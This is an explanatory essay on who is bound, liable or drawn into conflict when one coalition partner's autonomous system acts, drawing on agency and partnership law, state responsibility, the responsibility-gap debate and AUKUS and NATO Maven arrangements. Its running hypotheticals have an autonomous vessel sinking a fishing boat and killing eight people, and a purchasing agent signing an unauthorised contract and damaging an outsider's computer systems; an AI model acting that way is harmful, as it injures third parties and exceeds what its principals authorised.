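# Liability and entanglement when one partner's autonomous agent acts for a coalition

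## Being bound, being answerable and being drawn in

States and companies often pursue a goal together while only one of them operates the systems involved. A growing share of those systems are AI that acts without step-by-step human approval, such as an armed boat that picks its own targets or a program that places orders with suppliers. When such a system causes harm, the owner's partners may also be liable, or may be drawn into the owner's dispute. Agency and partnership law govern when one party's act commits another. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, governs who compensates an injured outsider, and the law of state responsibility covers similar questions between governments. Alliance theory, the branch of political science that studies why states join alliances and what the disadvantages of membership are, covers the risk of being drawn into a war.

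### A sunk boat and a bad contract

States A, B and C run a joint sea patrol. A owns and operates an armed autonomous vessel. Before the patrol, A used data from B to retrain the vessel's recognition model, the software that classifies what its sensors detect. C supplies the port and a live radar feed. The vessel fires on a fishing boat from state D and sinks it, killing eight people.

In the commercial version of the case, firms X, Y and Z share a venture, and X runs its purchasing agent, a program that finds suppliers, negotiates with them and signs contracts. The program signs a bad contract in the venture's name. It also damages the computer systems of an outsider that has no dealings with any of the three firms, and the outsider loses 12 million.

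Both groups are coalitions, meaning two or more states or organisations that pursue an agreed goal together under a treaty, a contract or an informal understanding. A and X are the fielding partners, the members that own or operate the system when it acts. The rest are supporting partners. Providing data, models, bases or money is enough to count as one, and so is political backing alone.

Computer scientists and lawyers mean different things by "agent". An autonomous agent is an AI system, whether a weapon or software, that chooses and carries out actions without step-by-step human approval. Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, uses the US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further human intervention. If an operator has picked the targets beforehand, the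 weapon counts as semi-autonomous. A legal agent is a person, such as a broker or a partner signing for a firm, whom the law allows to act for another, the principal, and to change the principal's legal position. Under current American agency law, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it and cannot be a legal agent. So X's program is not the venture's legal agent, but X, acting through the program, may be.

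### Three separate questions

When an autonomous agent acts for a coalition, a partner may be bound by promises made through the agent, answerable for repairing the damage it causes, or drawn into the conflict or lawsuit that follows. Each position has its own test, and a partner can be in any one without the others, so deciding who is "responsible" does not settle all three.

Suppose the supplier holding the bad contract had already filled ten orders from the same program, all on the venture's letterhead, and the venture had paid every invoice. American lawyers call the resulting power apparent authority. Under the test in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, a principal must have given some sign that another has authority, and the third party must hold a reasonable belief in that authority that is traceable to the sign. The test does not require carelessness, so the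 contract can bind the venture, and through it Y and Z, even if both firms supervised X well and had complained about the program from the start. Y and Z might not be bound if the supplier relied only on the program's own assurances, because its belief would not be traceable to anything the venture did.

The outsider whose systems were ruined signed nothing and held no beliefs about anyone's authority. Its claim rests on the damage, so X could owe the 12 million even if a court threw out the supply contract because nobody had authorised it. A could likewise be liable to the families of the eight dead, although it had promised them nothing.

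C may face trouble that has no legal basis. Suppose D's government fires a missile at C's port because the vessel refuels there. C is now in an armed conflict, whether or not it broke any rule by lending a port and a radar feed. Political scientists call it entanglement when an alliance draws a state into a costly conflict. Entrapment is the narrower case in which an ally's own risky or aggressive conduct draws the state in, though some authors use the word for both. The opposite danger is abandonment, when an ally withdraws support that is needed. A would face this if C closed the port the morning after the strike. For Z, the nearest equivalent of the missile is a lawsuit that it wins after two years of legal fees and lost customers.

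These differences matter to anyone drafting the coalition's paperwork. A clause limiting what X may sign does not protect Z from a claim by an outsider who neither read the clause nor bought anything. A promise from A to reimburse C for any award of damages is useful, but it does not protect the port.

### Kinds of answerability

Being answerable can itself mean several things, and the eight deaths could start three kinds of proceeding at once.

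| | Who answers | What the other side must show | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil liability | A person or company, sometimes a state in a domestic court | Damage, and a ground for shifting its cost: fault, a defective product or a rule of strict liability | Compensation |
| State responsibility | A state | Conduct that counts as the state's own and breaches its international obligations | Duties to stop and to make reparation |
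| Individual criminal guilt | A human being | A crime, usually with intent or knowledge | Punishment |

None of these excludes the others. Boutin points out that a soldier can be guilty under international criminal law while the state is also responsible for the same conduct. The rules for states come from the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments*, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers, completed in 2001. Under the articles, only an internationally wrongful act makes a state responsible. They do not cover the responsibility of international organisations or other non-state bodies.

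Boutin notes that a state can incur responsibility through the violation alone, without any damage, and even before deployment, for instance by acquiring a weapon without checking that it can comply with the law of war. If A accepted the retrained model without a proper check, it may have been in breach before the fishing boat sank. By the same logic, a state that committed no breach owes nothing under these articles, no matter how useful its port was.

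A finding of breach requires attribution, the legal step that treats conduct as the act of a particular state, organisation or company. States act only through people. For Boutin, autonomous weapons make attribution difficult when the operator had too little control over the machine for the usual link from person to state to be obvious. A coalition makes attribution harder still, because A's vessel may have been sailing under joint command.

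### The gap between human and machine

The best-known worry about machines like A's vessel is that nobody will deserve the blame for what they do. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave this worry its name. It argues that people can rightly be held responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. This works well enough for ordinary machines, because the manual describes what the device will do, and an operator who uses it as described takes over both control and responsibility. For example, we blame the maker if a candle explodes, but the user if they burn down the house with it.

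The arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning in use, because no manual can list what it will do. One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great expense. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Better engineering cannot remove such errors altogether, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Society must then either give up these machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can justly be held answerable.

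Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, moved the problem to war and made it harder. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned, and it has reasons for the attack, though none that could justify it. Sparrow asks who should stand trial. The programmers may have warned the buyer of the system's limits, and if it has since learned from experience, they are no more responsible for its actions than parents are for those of children who have left home. The commanding officer seems a better candidate if autonomy only makes the weapon less accurate, since a gunner can be held responsible for shells that land wide. But if the machine really selects its targets, punishing the officer means punishing someone for a decision they did not control. Punishing the machine is pointless unless it can suffer in a way that a victim's family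 would recognise as suffering.

Sparrow argues that the closest parallel to an autonomous weapon is a child soldier, who is too independent for a commander to control and too immature to bear the blame. He holds that a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths in it, so deploying autonomous weapons is unethical. Having a human approve each shot does not fully solve the problem, because that person may depend on an AI system for information about the surroundings.

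Several writers reject the conclusion. Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, argues that unpredictability leaves no moral gap. Leaders who deployed a weapon they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable are responsible for the results, and designers and operators with the same knowledge share that responsibility. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) attributes any gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, which find it convenient to treat a machine's output as shielding them from moral responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, accept Sparrow's premise that someone must answer and propose a "blank check", by which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machine does. That person still lacks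 control over the machine but, having volunteered, has less reason than a scapegoat to complain of unfairness.

Miller's answer fits A's vessel well, because A retrained the model ashore and its officers could have tested the new version before sailing. Nobody can do that with a lift that changes every day. Miller denies only a moral gap, though, and allows that a legal one may remain. For the vessel, that gap would lie in criminal law, where guilt is harder to establish. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, points out that accidents with military AI fall outside the definitions of war crimes when the humans involved had neither intent nor knowledge. Eight people could therefore be dead with no criminal to try, although someone may still pay compensation. Matthias mostly treats moral and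 legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is, but acknowledges that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

### Many hands

Responsibility was hard to assign even before machines were involved. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual responses blame the top of the hierarchy or the whole collective, and Thompson thought that both distort what responsibility means. It is better to ask whether each official's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it.

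More people meet these criteria than one might expect. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects the excuse that "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If this excused one official, it would excuse all the others, and no one would be responsible. Ignorance is also a weak excuse, because an executive need only have foreseen that blunders of that kind were likely, not the particular blunder. Even so, Thompson concedes that the harm can exceed the sum of everyone's faults. Thompson proposes appointing overseers in advance to answer for how the organisation works, but admits that this adds to the number of people involved.

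AI agents tend to create both Matthias's gap, which can arise with one operator and one machine, and Thompson's, which can arise among many people without an autonomous machine. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) observes that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over an agent, whose behaviour may depend on a system prompt, a user's prompt, the model's own output, its tools and other agents.

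Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, state this difficulty as a theorem. They require that responsibility follow causal contribution, that nobody bear more than they could foresee, that at least one party bear a real share, and that the shares account for the whole outcome. In their model, once the machines' autonomy passes a threshold and humans and machines influence one another in a loop, no scheme that assigns responsibility to individual parties can meet all four conditions. Roughly, each party can foresee too little for the shares to add up to the whole. The result applies to a formal model and does not rule out collective schemes. Tibebu and Shemtaga point to joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the whole loss from any one of the liable parties. The party that pays may then have recourse, a right to recover a share from the others.

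### The gap between partners

If A had patrolled alone, D could have ignored most of this. The vessel belonged to A's navy, so D would have sent its claim to A's government, however confused matters were among A's programmers, analysts and admirals. With a coalition, D has to work out which government to address.

International law gives it little help. Nollkaemper (2018) explains in *The duality of shared responsibility* that, under the dominant principle, each state answers only for its own wrong, whatever its connection to the others. A can reply that it relied in good faith on a model trained on B's data. B can reply that it handed over data and had no say in when the vessel fired, and C that its radar feed was accurate. All three replies could be true, and each contribution may then be too small to count as a wrong, although together they killed eight people.

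D also has to find out who did what. Nollkaemper recalls that Saddam Hussein brought a case against 21 states at the European Court of Human Rights over the invasion of Iraq, and that the court rejected it partly because he could not show what each state had done. The Netherlands and the United Nations both denied responsibility for what happened to the people whom peacekeepers evicted from the United Nations compound at Srebrenica in 1995, and in effect blamed each other. Both disputes arose without an autonomous machine. Nollkaemper admits that nobody has systematically measured how often contributions too small to count as wrongs add up to serious harm.

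AI makes it harder for the partners themselves to know what they contributed. In a 2026 scenario from The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, a commander receives a strike recommendation from a partner's model at 0247. The partner's staff have spent sixteen hours building the case. The screen shows a confidence of 0.94, and the commander has ninety seconds to decide, of which the legal officer may use thirty. "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" the commander asks. The commander answers for the strike under Australian law but did not build or review the model and cannot fully audit it. The same person therefore has to handle both the difficulty of judging a machine's output and the differences between partners.

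The partners may also disagree about what counts as an error. Every ally that fields autonomous systems builds in its own national rules on when a machine may engage, as Global Security Review notes, so in a combined force one system might fire on a contact that another would leave alone. The shot that sank the fishing boat could have broken C's rules and complied with A's. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that allies who disagree about their responsibilities may become less willing to share risk or operate alongside one another.

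Nollkaemper points out, however, that states can benefit when responsibility is hard to assign, and may even join a coalition only on that condition. C might never have lent its port if it had expected to pay for any damage A's vessel caused.

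## How partners share autonomous systems today

In the sea patrol, one partner both owns and operates the vessel. Real partners often divide the work further, and a claim after an accident will depend on who did what. Five roles matter most. The owner holds title to the machine or software. The trainer builds its model or supplies the training data. The host provides infrastructure such as servers, a base or a radio link. The commander sets the system's tasks, and the holder of the stop control can halt it.

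Armed forces and companies currently share autonomous systems by exchanging models and parts, handing over the controls, buying a system through an alliance, or linking several companies' software in a chain. Most public evidence on the military arrangements comes from the participating governments' press releases, which describe successful trials and rarely mention failures.

### Exchanging models and parts

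AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its Pillar II programme develops advanced military technology, including AI. On 28 April 2023 the partners tested jointly developed AI on surveillance drones at Upavon Airfield in England. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) reports that the partners retrained models while the drones were in flight and exchanged models between the three countries' aircraft.

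Retraining a model in flight makes it harder to check. Partner A had time to run tests ashore, but a partner that receives a model retrained twenty minutes earlier may have to use it unchecked.

The 2024 trial, at an exercise hosted by the US Army, went as far as a simulated strike. According to GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous, AI-enabled sensing systems*, a British RedKite drone searched for opposing forces, adjusting its search to the data it collected, while a second drone took detailed pictures for confirmation. The system sent the results to an operations centre, where an "AI officer" verified them and authorised an Australian XT-8 drone to carry out the simulated strike on the target the British drone had found.

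The models were also a joint product. According to the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*, a combined AUKUS team retrained the AI and loaded it onto the drones, and several private companies supported the British side. Kimberly Sablon, who led the US Defense Department's work on trusted AI, told GPS World that each nation used to train its own models on its own data for its own machines, but that the three could now use any combination of datasets, models, algorithms and platforms. She also told the Australian Department of Defence (2024) that the coalition no longer trained its systems solely on US operational data. Combining data probably makes the models better, but it also makes mistakes harder to trace. If a model trained on three countries' data misidentifies a fishing boat as a warship, nobody may be able to show whose data caused the error.

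The partners have since tried the same approach on a crewed aircraft. In July 2025 they ran jointly developed algorithms on an Australian P-8A patrol plane, according to the Australian Department of Defence's list of trials. The algorithms analysed data from the three nations' sonobuoys, floating devices that listen for submarines. Australia owned the plane, but its crew relied on software and data from all three countries.

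In March 2026 Australian, American and British soldiers programmed swarms of up to six drones over Salisbury Plain in England, up from two in earlier activities. Operators assigned an area and a type of mission, and the swarming software divided up the area, scanned it for possible targets and sent back images (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). Running the swarm also helped to train its models, which got better at spotting targets among the trees through repeated rounds of identification and confirmation. Engineers could retrain a model in the field and quickly pass it to a partner, which Hing-Wah Kwok, an Australian defence scientist, called "a real force multiplier". Sharing models this quickly could also spread one country's training error to another country's drones the same day.

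Hardware is becoming interchangeable too. In a test off Scotland on 13 September 2026, the Royal Navy's uncrewed submarine Excalibur launched an inert Mk 48 torpedo, which the United States and Australia had developed together (Rafidiarimanda, *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, 2026). Britain will lead work on three devices for all three countries' underwater vehicles: a sonar, a submarine-hunting sensor and a device that acts on a target without striking it. The partners expect to have them from 2027 (Naval Today, *Three new sensor payloads to help AUKUS UUVs detect underwater threats*, 2026). Australia's own vehicles could carry sea mines, among other loads (Australian Defence Ministers, *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities*, 2026).

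Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Launches First Pillar II Signature Project in Undersea Autonomy* reports that any weapons in the joint underwater project will be under human control. This leaves open which country's personnel will have that control when the vehicle, sensor and weapon come from different countries.

### Handing over the controls

Partners can also change who operates a machine without changing the machine itself. The Royal Navy (2024) reported that during a September 2024 exercise in Portugal, sailors from the three AUKUS navies controlled vessels in Australia, more than 10,000 miles away. In October, operators in the United States controlled systems near Jervis Bay, on Australia's east coast, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the American coast. A system called Strike Net let Britain run American and Australian equipment and let the United States and Australia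 run British equipment.

The Royal Navy (2024) describes the equipment under Strike Net as "remotely-piloted", but Australia's defence department calls the October machines autonomous. A boat steered by a person on another continent is not an autonomous agent in the sense used here, because that person makes the decisions. The exercises are better evidence that partners can pass control across borders than that they trust each other's machines to act alone.

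Partners can also hand control back. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners make waves acoustic communication testing* (2025) describes a July 2025 exercise involving a very large British underwater vehicle in British waters. Staff at Jervis Bay in Australia had mission control of the vehicle and transferred control back to Britain. If an accident happened within minutes of such a transfer, the time recorded in a log might be the most important evidence.

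The two governments describe this event differently. The Australian account refers to "mission control", while the Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes* (2026) presents it as proof that the partners can assume command of each other's assets. Mission control need not mean command. An Australian at the console could be carrying out British orders, in which case Britain would still command the vehicle in the ordinary military sense. The difference could matter a great deal in a dispute over which state an attack is attributed to, since attribution under international law depends on who had factual command over the conduct.

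The next large exercise in the series, Maritime Big Play, began in late 2025, and Australia published its account in February 2026. More than 200 people from the three countries tested about 30 systems on Australia's east coast. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence tests cutting edge autonomous capabilities during AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026) reports that an Australian OWL-B, a drone that destroys itself when it attacks, struck a target at long range. Companies adapted their equipment during the exercise, which is useful for engineers but means that a partner may operate a different version from the one it inspected.

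The partners now want to make handovers routine. The Royal Navy's plans for 2026 include common command-and-control software for the three fleets and a shared environment for simulating operations. US Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Partners Complete Successful Tests of Autonomous and Networked Systems* (2024) described a future AUKUS-wide control system that would combine the best elements of the three current ones. An operator could then take over a partner's vessel without first learning the partner's software, but a fault in the common system could affect all three fleets.

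Sometimes a partner only relays messages. Australian Defence Magazine's *Trilateral experiment tests autonomous maritime systems* (2026) describes an experiment in Japan in which a Japanese underwater vehicle sent its position to an Australian communication device. The device passed it to an American gateway, which relayed it to an American ground station, and a command then travelled back through the network to the vehicle. Australia did not own the vehicle or run the ground station, but an order to stop sent over that link would have depended on Australian equipment. If the order had never arrived, Australia would have had to explain why.

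### A system NATO owns

NATO has bought a system for its own headquarters. On 25 March 2025 it finalised the purchase of the Maven Smart System from Palantir, an American software company, for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. NCIA, the NATO agency that made the purchase, reports in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) that the acquisition took six months from the written requirement, making it one of the fastest in the alliance's history. Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the allies had agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition.

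Maven brings data from many sources into a single searchable database. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* explains that an officer can use it to look up a friendly unit's supplies, targeting data on a possible adversary, or social-media reports of unrest. Finding these used to take hours or days of searching incompatible databases. NCIA also lists targeting and planning among Maven's uses.

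As described here, Maven mainly assists officers who make the decisions, so it does not fully meet the definition of an autonomous agent, though it may move closer to one. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* reports that Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, said in 2026 that the team was working to connect sensors and weapons across the member countries. A separate project at NATO Allied Command Transformation would use software to reduce 10,000 potential targets to a ranked list of 1,000 and choose the best weapon for each threat. Human judgment would remain "the ultimate authority", but people would start from the list the software had already shortened.

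Maven reached what NATO calls "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026. NATO's security board also cleared it for the alliance's classified network, which allows its use in real missions as well as exercises. "Technical" here means that the system met its requirements. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) makes clear that NATO had yet to extend it to all the subordinate headquarters.

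Rozouvan, in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, quotes David as saying that NATO owns the system and keeps its data on its own servers in its own data centres. On that account, NATO itself is the partner fielding the system, and a victim may have to bring a claim against an organisation that the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility do not cover.

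The work of building Maven is much more spread out. Palantir developed the software, and NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) reports that NATO's own programmers, engineers and analysts also work on it. Maven can run models from Mistral, a French company, and Meta, an American one. Headquarters staff build applications on top of it, and David counted more than 50 in 2025. If a planner relies on a wrong entry about a building, the error could have started with a member state's sensor, a commercial model or an application that an officer wrote after a short course.

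Member states keep control of their own armed forces' systems, and several have kept Maven out of them. Gray (2026) reports in *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* that Germany and France have not adopted Maven nationally because they worry about depending on an American company. The head of Germany's cyber command called it "inconceivable" for a private company's employees to have access to the national military database. Palantir replied that customers decide whether its staff take part, and that any who did would be security-cleared citizens of the country concerned. France has tested its own command system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise. AFCEA reports that the Dutch House of Representatives wants an alternative to Palantir within two years.

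A state that declines to use Maven in its own forces is only partly protected. Germany's forces do not use Maven, but a German unit under NATO command could receive orders from a headquarters that had used it to plan the operation.

### Chains of companies

In commerce, the roles can be spread across companies that have never dealt with each other. Suppose company X licenses the language model behind its purchasing agent from a developer and runs the agent on a cloud company's servers. Company Y's stock-keeping agent sends X's agent a request for parts. X's agent asks a supplier's sales agent for a price, and the sales agent passes a credit check to a bank's agent. The contract may be signed before anyone at X has read any of the messages. X is the deployer, Y is in effect its customer, and the model's developer may not know that the transaction took place. If a quantity was misread, the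 error could have occurred at any step, so dividing the loss between the companies is a separate problem.

Maven's supply chain already separates several of these roles. Mistral and Meta develop models, Palantir supplies the platform, and NATO deploys it for its headquarters. After an industry day in November 2025, companies from France, Germany, Finland and the United Kingdom also connected their products to the platform, so a single interface can depend on many firms. The comparison is limited because the customer is military and these products plug into a shared platform, whereas the agents in X's chain delegate tasks to one another.

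A supplier may also leave or change the terms. Google was the first contractor on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme from which the system grew, and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. In October 2026, Ukraine reported that restrictions on Starshield, a military satellite service that uses SpaceX's Starlink network, had stopped terminals from working on fast-moving platforms. This hampered the interceptor drones that Ukraine uses against Russian attacks. Gray notes that American officials, Ukrainian officials and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave conflicting explanations. Some Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive, because Donald Trump had just demanded that Ukraine stop hitting Russian oil refineries.

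Whatever the reason, someone other than the army flying a drone could also halt it. A limit on speed was enough to disrupt the defence, so no one had to switch off the whole service.

The episode led European officials to ask whether someone could do the same to Maven. Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for the UK and Europe, told Reuters that there are "no kill switches" and that neither the company nor the US government could turn the system off. Mosley has a commercial interest in saying so, but his claim is consistent with David's statement that the software's data sits on NATO's own servers. It is weaker evidence of how well Maven would work after several years without Palantir's updates.

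### Who holds which role

The stop control is the hardest role to assign from the public record. The officer in the 2024 AUKUS trial could presumably have withheld approval for the strike, but the governments have not said who could recall a machine already under way. Hosts have slower control. C can close its port to prevent the vessel's next patrol, but this would not have stopped the shot that sank the fishing boat.

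In the table, "split" marks a role that several partners hold, either together or in turn. The last row describes X's purchasing program.

| Form of sharing | Owner | Trainer | Host | Commander | Stop control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged models and parts (AUKUS drones) | Each state owns its drones | Split: joint team, data from several states | Split: national drones, shared command hub in 2026 | Split: soldiers from three states programmed the 2026 swarms | Officer's approval for the 2024 strike; otherwise not public |
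| Handed-over control (AUKUS vessels) | One state for each vessel | Not public | Split: one state's vessel, another's control room, sometimes a third's relay | Split: operation passes to a partner and back; formal command may stay with the owner | Not public; owner and operator may both hold it |
| Alliance purchase (NATO's Maven) | NATO | Split: Palantir, model developers, NATO staff | NATO data centres | NATO headquarters | NATO, according to Palantir |
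| Chain of companies (X's program) | Split: X owns the program, the developer owns the model | Split: developer and X | Cloud company | Split: X sets the limits, Y's agent sends requests | Split: X, developer and cloud company |

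## When one partner's agent can bind the others

Suppose X's purchasing program signs a contract in the name of the water-pump venture X runs with Y and Z. The contract commits the venture to buy 3 million worth of valves at twice the market price, and nobody at Y or Z saw it beforehand. X is short of cash, so the supplier wants Y or Z to pay. The supplier must show that the program's act counts as X's and that X had the power to commit its partners. Courts usually accept the first point readily. The second is harder to establish, because it depends on what Y and Z said and did, and on whether the three firms have become legal partners, perhaps without meaning to.

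### Authority and ratification

DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that agency requires both sides to agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under its control. A shared interest is not enough. In the American case *Batzel v. Smith*, a company had paid $8,000 to sponsor a website whose operator published an email accusing a woman of owning looted paintings. She sued both the operator and the sponsor. The judges agreed that the sponsor was not liable for the operator's actions, because the sponsorship agreement gave it no right to control what the operator published. The sponsor expected to benefit, but that did not make the operator its agent, since almost everyone who signs a contract expects to benefit. By the same reasoning, a partner that only supplies money or data for X's program does not become X's principal.

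In an agency relationship, actual authority can bind the principal in advance. Under the Restatement, as reproduced by Open Casebook, an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act that way. The principal need not have mentioned the particular act. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask how to send it. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75, and probably has authority to do so because the boss stressed the urgency and set no price.

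Two of DeMott's cases show how much a principal must do to create apparent authority, which requires that the outsider's belief in the agent's authority be traceable to the principal. In one, *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, a man emailed a railway company from a Recovery Express address and offered to buy old railcars for scrap. He took the cars away, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The railway sued Recovery Express, which had given him the address but did not employ him. The railway lost because an email address shows that the holder has some connection with a company, but not what he may sign on its behalf. The court observed that otherwise a night watchman with a company address could make the same contracts as the president.

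In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), the court held Edison's company to a promise its agent was not authorised to make. The company hired singers for recitals that compared their live voices with its recordings. It had told the agent to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue, but the agent offered unconditional fees, as was normal in the music business, and the singers knew nothing of the restriction. DeMott adds that apparent authority also helps outsiders when a principal did authorise a deal, regrets it, and denies having done so.

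If someone signs a deal for a company without authority, the company can ratify it later, either expressly or through conduct from which others can reasonably infer consent. The law then treats the act as authorised from the start. Under the Restatement, the signer must have acted or claimed to act for the company, and the company must know the material facts and accept the whole deal before the outsider withdraws. Suppose an office manager with no power to buy vehicles orders a van in the firm's name. If the director reads the order and then uses the van for deliveries for a month, the firm has probably ratified the purchase and cannot keep the van while rejecting the finance charges.

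### Contracts made by software

The program cannot be the agent in any of these situations, because under the Restatement only a person can be a principal or an agent. Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that "person" covers individuals, governments and organisations able to hold rights and owe obligations. DeMott compares programs to other instruments, such as typewriters and fax machines. A user therefore has fewer defences than an employer. An employer may escape liability for an accident that an employee causes while on a private errand, but a user cannot argue that a malfunctioning program was acting for its own purposes.

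American legislation takes the same approach. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under section 14 (Massachusetts Legislature, *Section 14*), the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no one knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. According to the act's official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. X therefore cannot escape the valve contract by proving that none of its staff meant to buy valves. But section 14 does not settle whether X could sign for Y and Z.

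The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations' trade-law commission adopted in 2024 as a template for national legislation, pays more attention to systems that several companies help to run. The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they have not, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose. The accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025), lists evidence that may identify this person:

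- who deployed the system;
- who controlled its settings and the action;
- who benefited from the action;
- the nature and purpose of the contract;
- the customs of the trade and the parties' past dealings.

X deployed the purchasing program and set its limits, so the purchase is probably attributable to X and not to the cloud company or the model developer. If Y's stock-keeping program requested the valves, the supplier can point out that Y benefited too, but that benefit is weaker evidence than X's control of the purchasing program. The guide leaves agency law in place and acknowledges that the user may well be acting for somebody else.

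Under the Model Law, a surprising result does not by itself prevent attribution, but an optional article protects the user in narrow circumstances. The supplier could not rely on the purchase if X could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that X did not expect it. Paying twice the market price probably would not meet this test, since buyers often make bad bargains. An order for 40,000 valves might meet it if the supplier knew that the venture made 500 pumps a year.

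Singapore's highest court considered a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2*. A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange caused other customers' accounts to buy ether from B2C2, a trading firm, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges upheld Quoine's liability for reversing them.

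The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) held that the algorithms had formed valid contracts, although neither side knew beforehand that there would be a trade or on what terms. Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 should not be able to exploit. The court therefore examined whether B2C2's programmer had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and had written the program to take advantage of this. Knowledge acquired after the programming also counted, up to the moment of the contract, so a trader could not notice a mistake and simply leave the algorithm running. The majority found no such exploitation.

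The reasoning in *Quoine* concerned deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. A purchasing agent built on a language model may not, and the people who trained the model probably never thought about valves. A court could look instead at whoever at X configured the program, but *Quoine* does not settle whether it should. The Model Law covers both kinds of program, but its drafters considered a rule on state of mind and left the question to judges.

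*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) is better known but decided less than people often assume. A chatbot on the airline's website told a customer travelling after a death in the family that he could claim a bereavement discount retroactively, contrary to the airline's policy. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded C$650.88 in damages. Desai and Riedl describe the chatbot as having promised a price that the airline did not want to offer, but the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, a tort that covers careless false statements. The case supports the view that a company is responsible for what its software tells customers. It is weaker evidence that a promise made by software creates a contract, and it does not bind other courts.

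### Partners as each other's agents

Even if Y and Z gave X no specific authority and never dealt with the supplier, they may owe the price because they are X's partners. Under section 301 of the Revised Uniform Partnership Act, the model for most American states' partnership laws, each partner is an agent of the partnership for the purpose of its business. A partner's act that appears to be in the ordinary course of that business binds the firm unless the partner had no authority in the matter and the outsider knew this or had received notification of it. An act outside the ordinary course binds the firm only if the other partners authorised it.

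Section 5 of the UK's Partnership Act 1890 is similar but adds one exception. An unauthorised act does not bind the firm if the outsider neither knew nor believed that the person acting was a partner. If the program had exceeded its authority and signed only as X, with a supplier that had never heard of the venture, Y and Z could rely on this exception in England.

A partner cannot necessarily avoid liability by objecting. In *National Biscuit Co. v. Stroud* (1959), a North Carolina case, one of two partners in a grocery told a supplier that he would not be responsible for any more bread. The other partner ordered more anyway, and the court held the objector liable for the $171.04 bill. One partner out of two is not a majority, so he could not take away the other's power to buy ordinary stock. Y and Z, however, can together outvote X. They could withdraw X's authority to buy valves, and the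 withdrawal would bind any supplier they had told.

Even if the three firms call their arrangement a joint venture, it may still be a partnership. Under section 202 of the American act, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether or not they intend to. UK law defines partnership as carrying on a business in common with a view of profit. American law presumes that someone who receives a share of the profits is a partner, unless the share is paid as something else, such as wages, rent or repayment of a debt. Sharing gross revenue does not by itself prove partnership.

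Many American courts treat a joint venture much like a partnership for a single project. The tests vary by state, but courts commonly look for an agreement, a common purpose, shared profits and losses, and a joint right of control. Control is often the hardest of these to judge when a program does the work. If Y and Z can vote on the program's budget and its list of approved suppliers, they have a say in the business even if they never work with the software.

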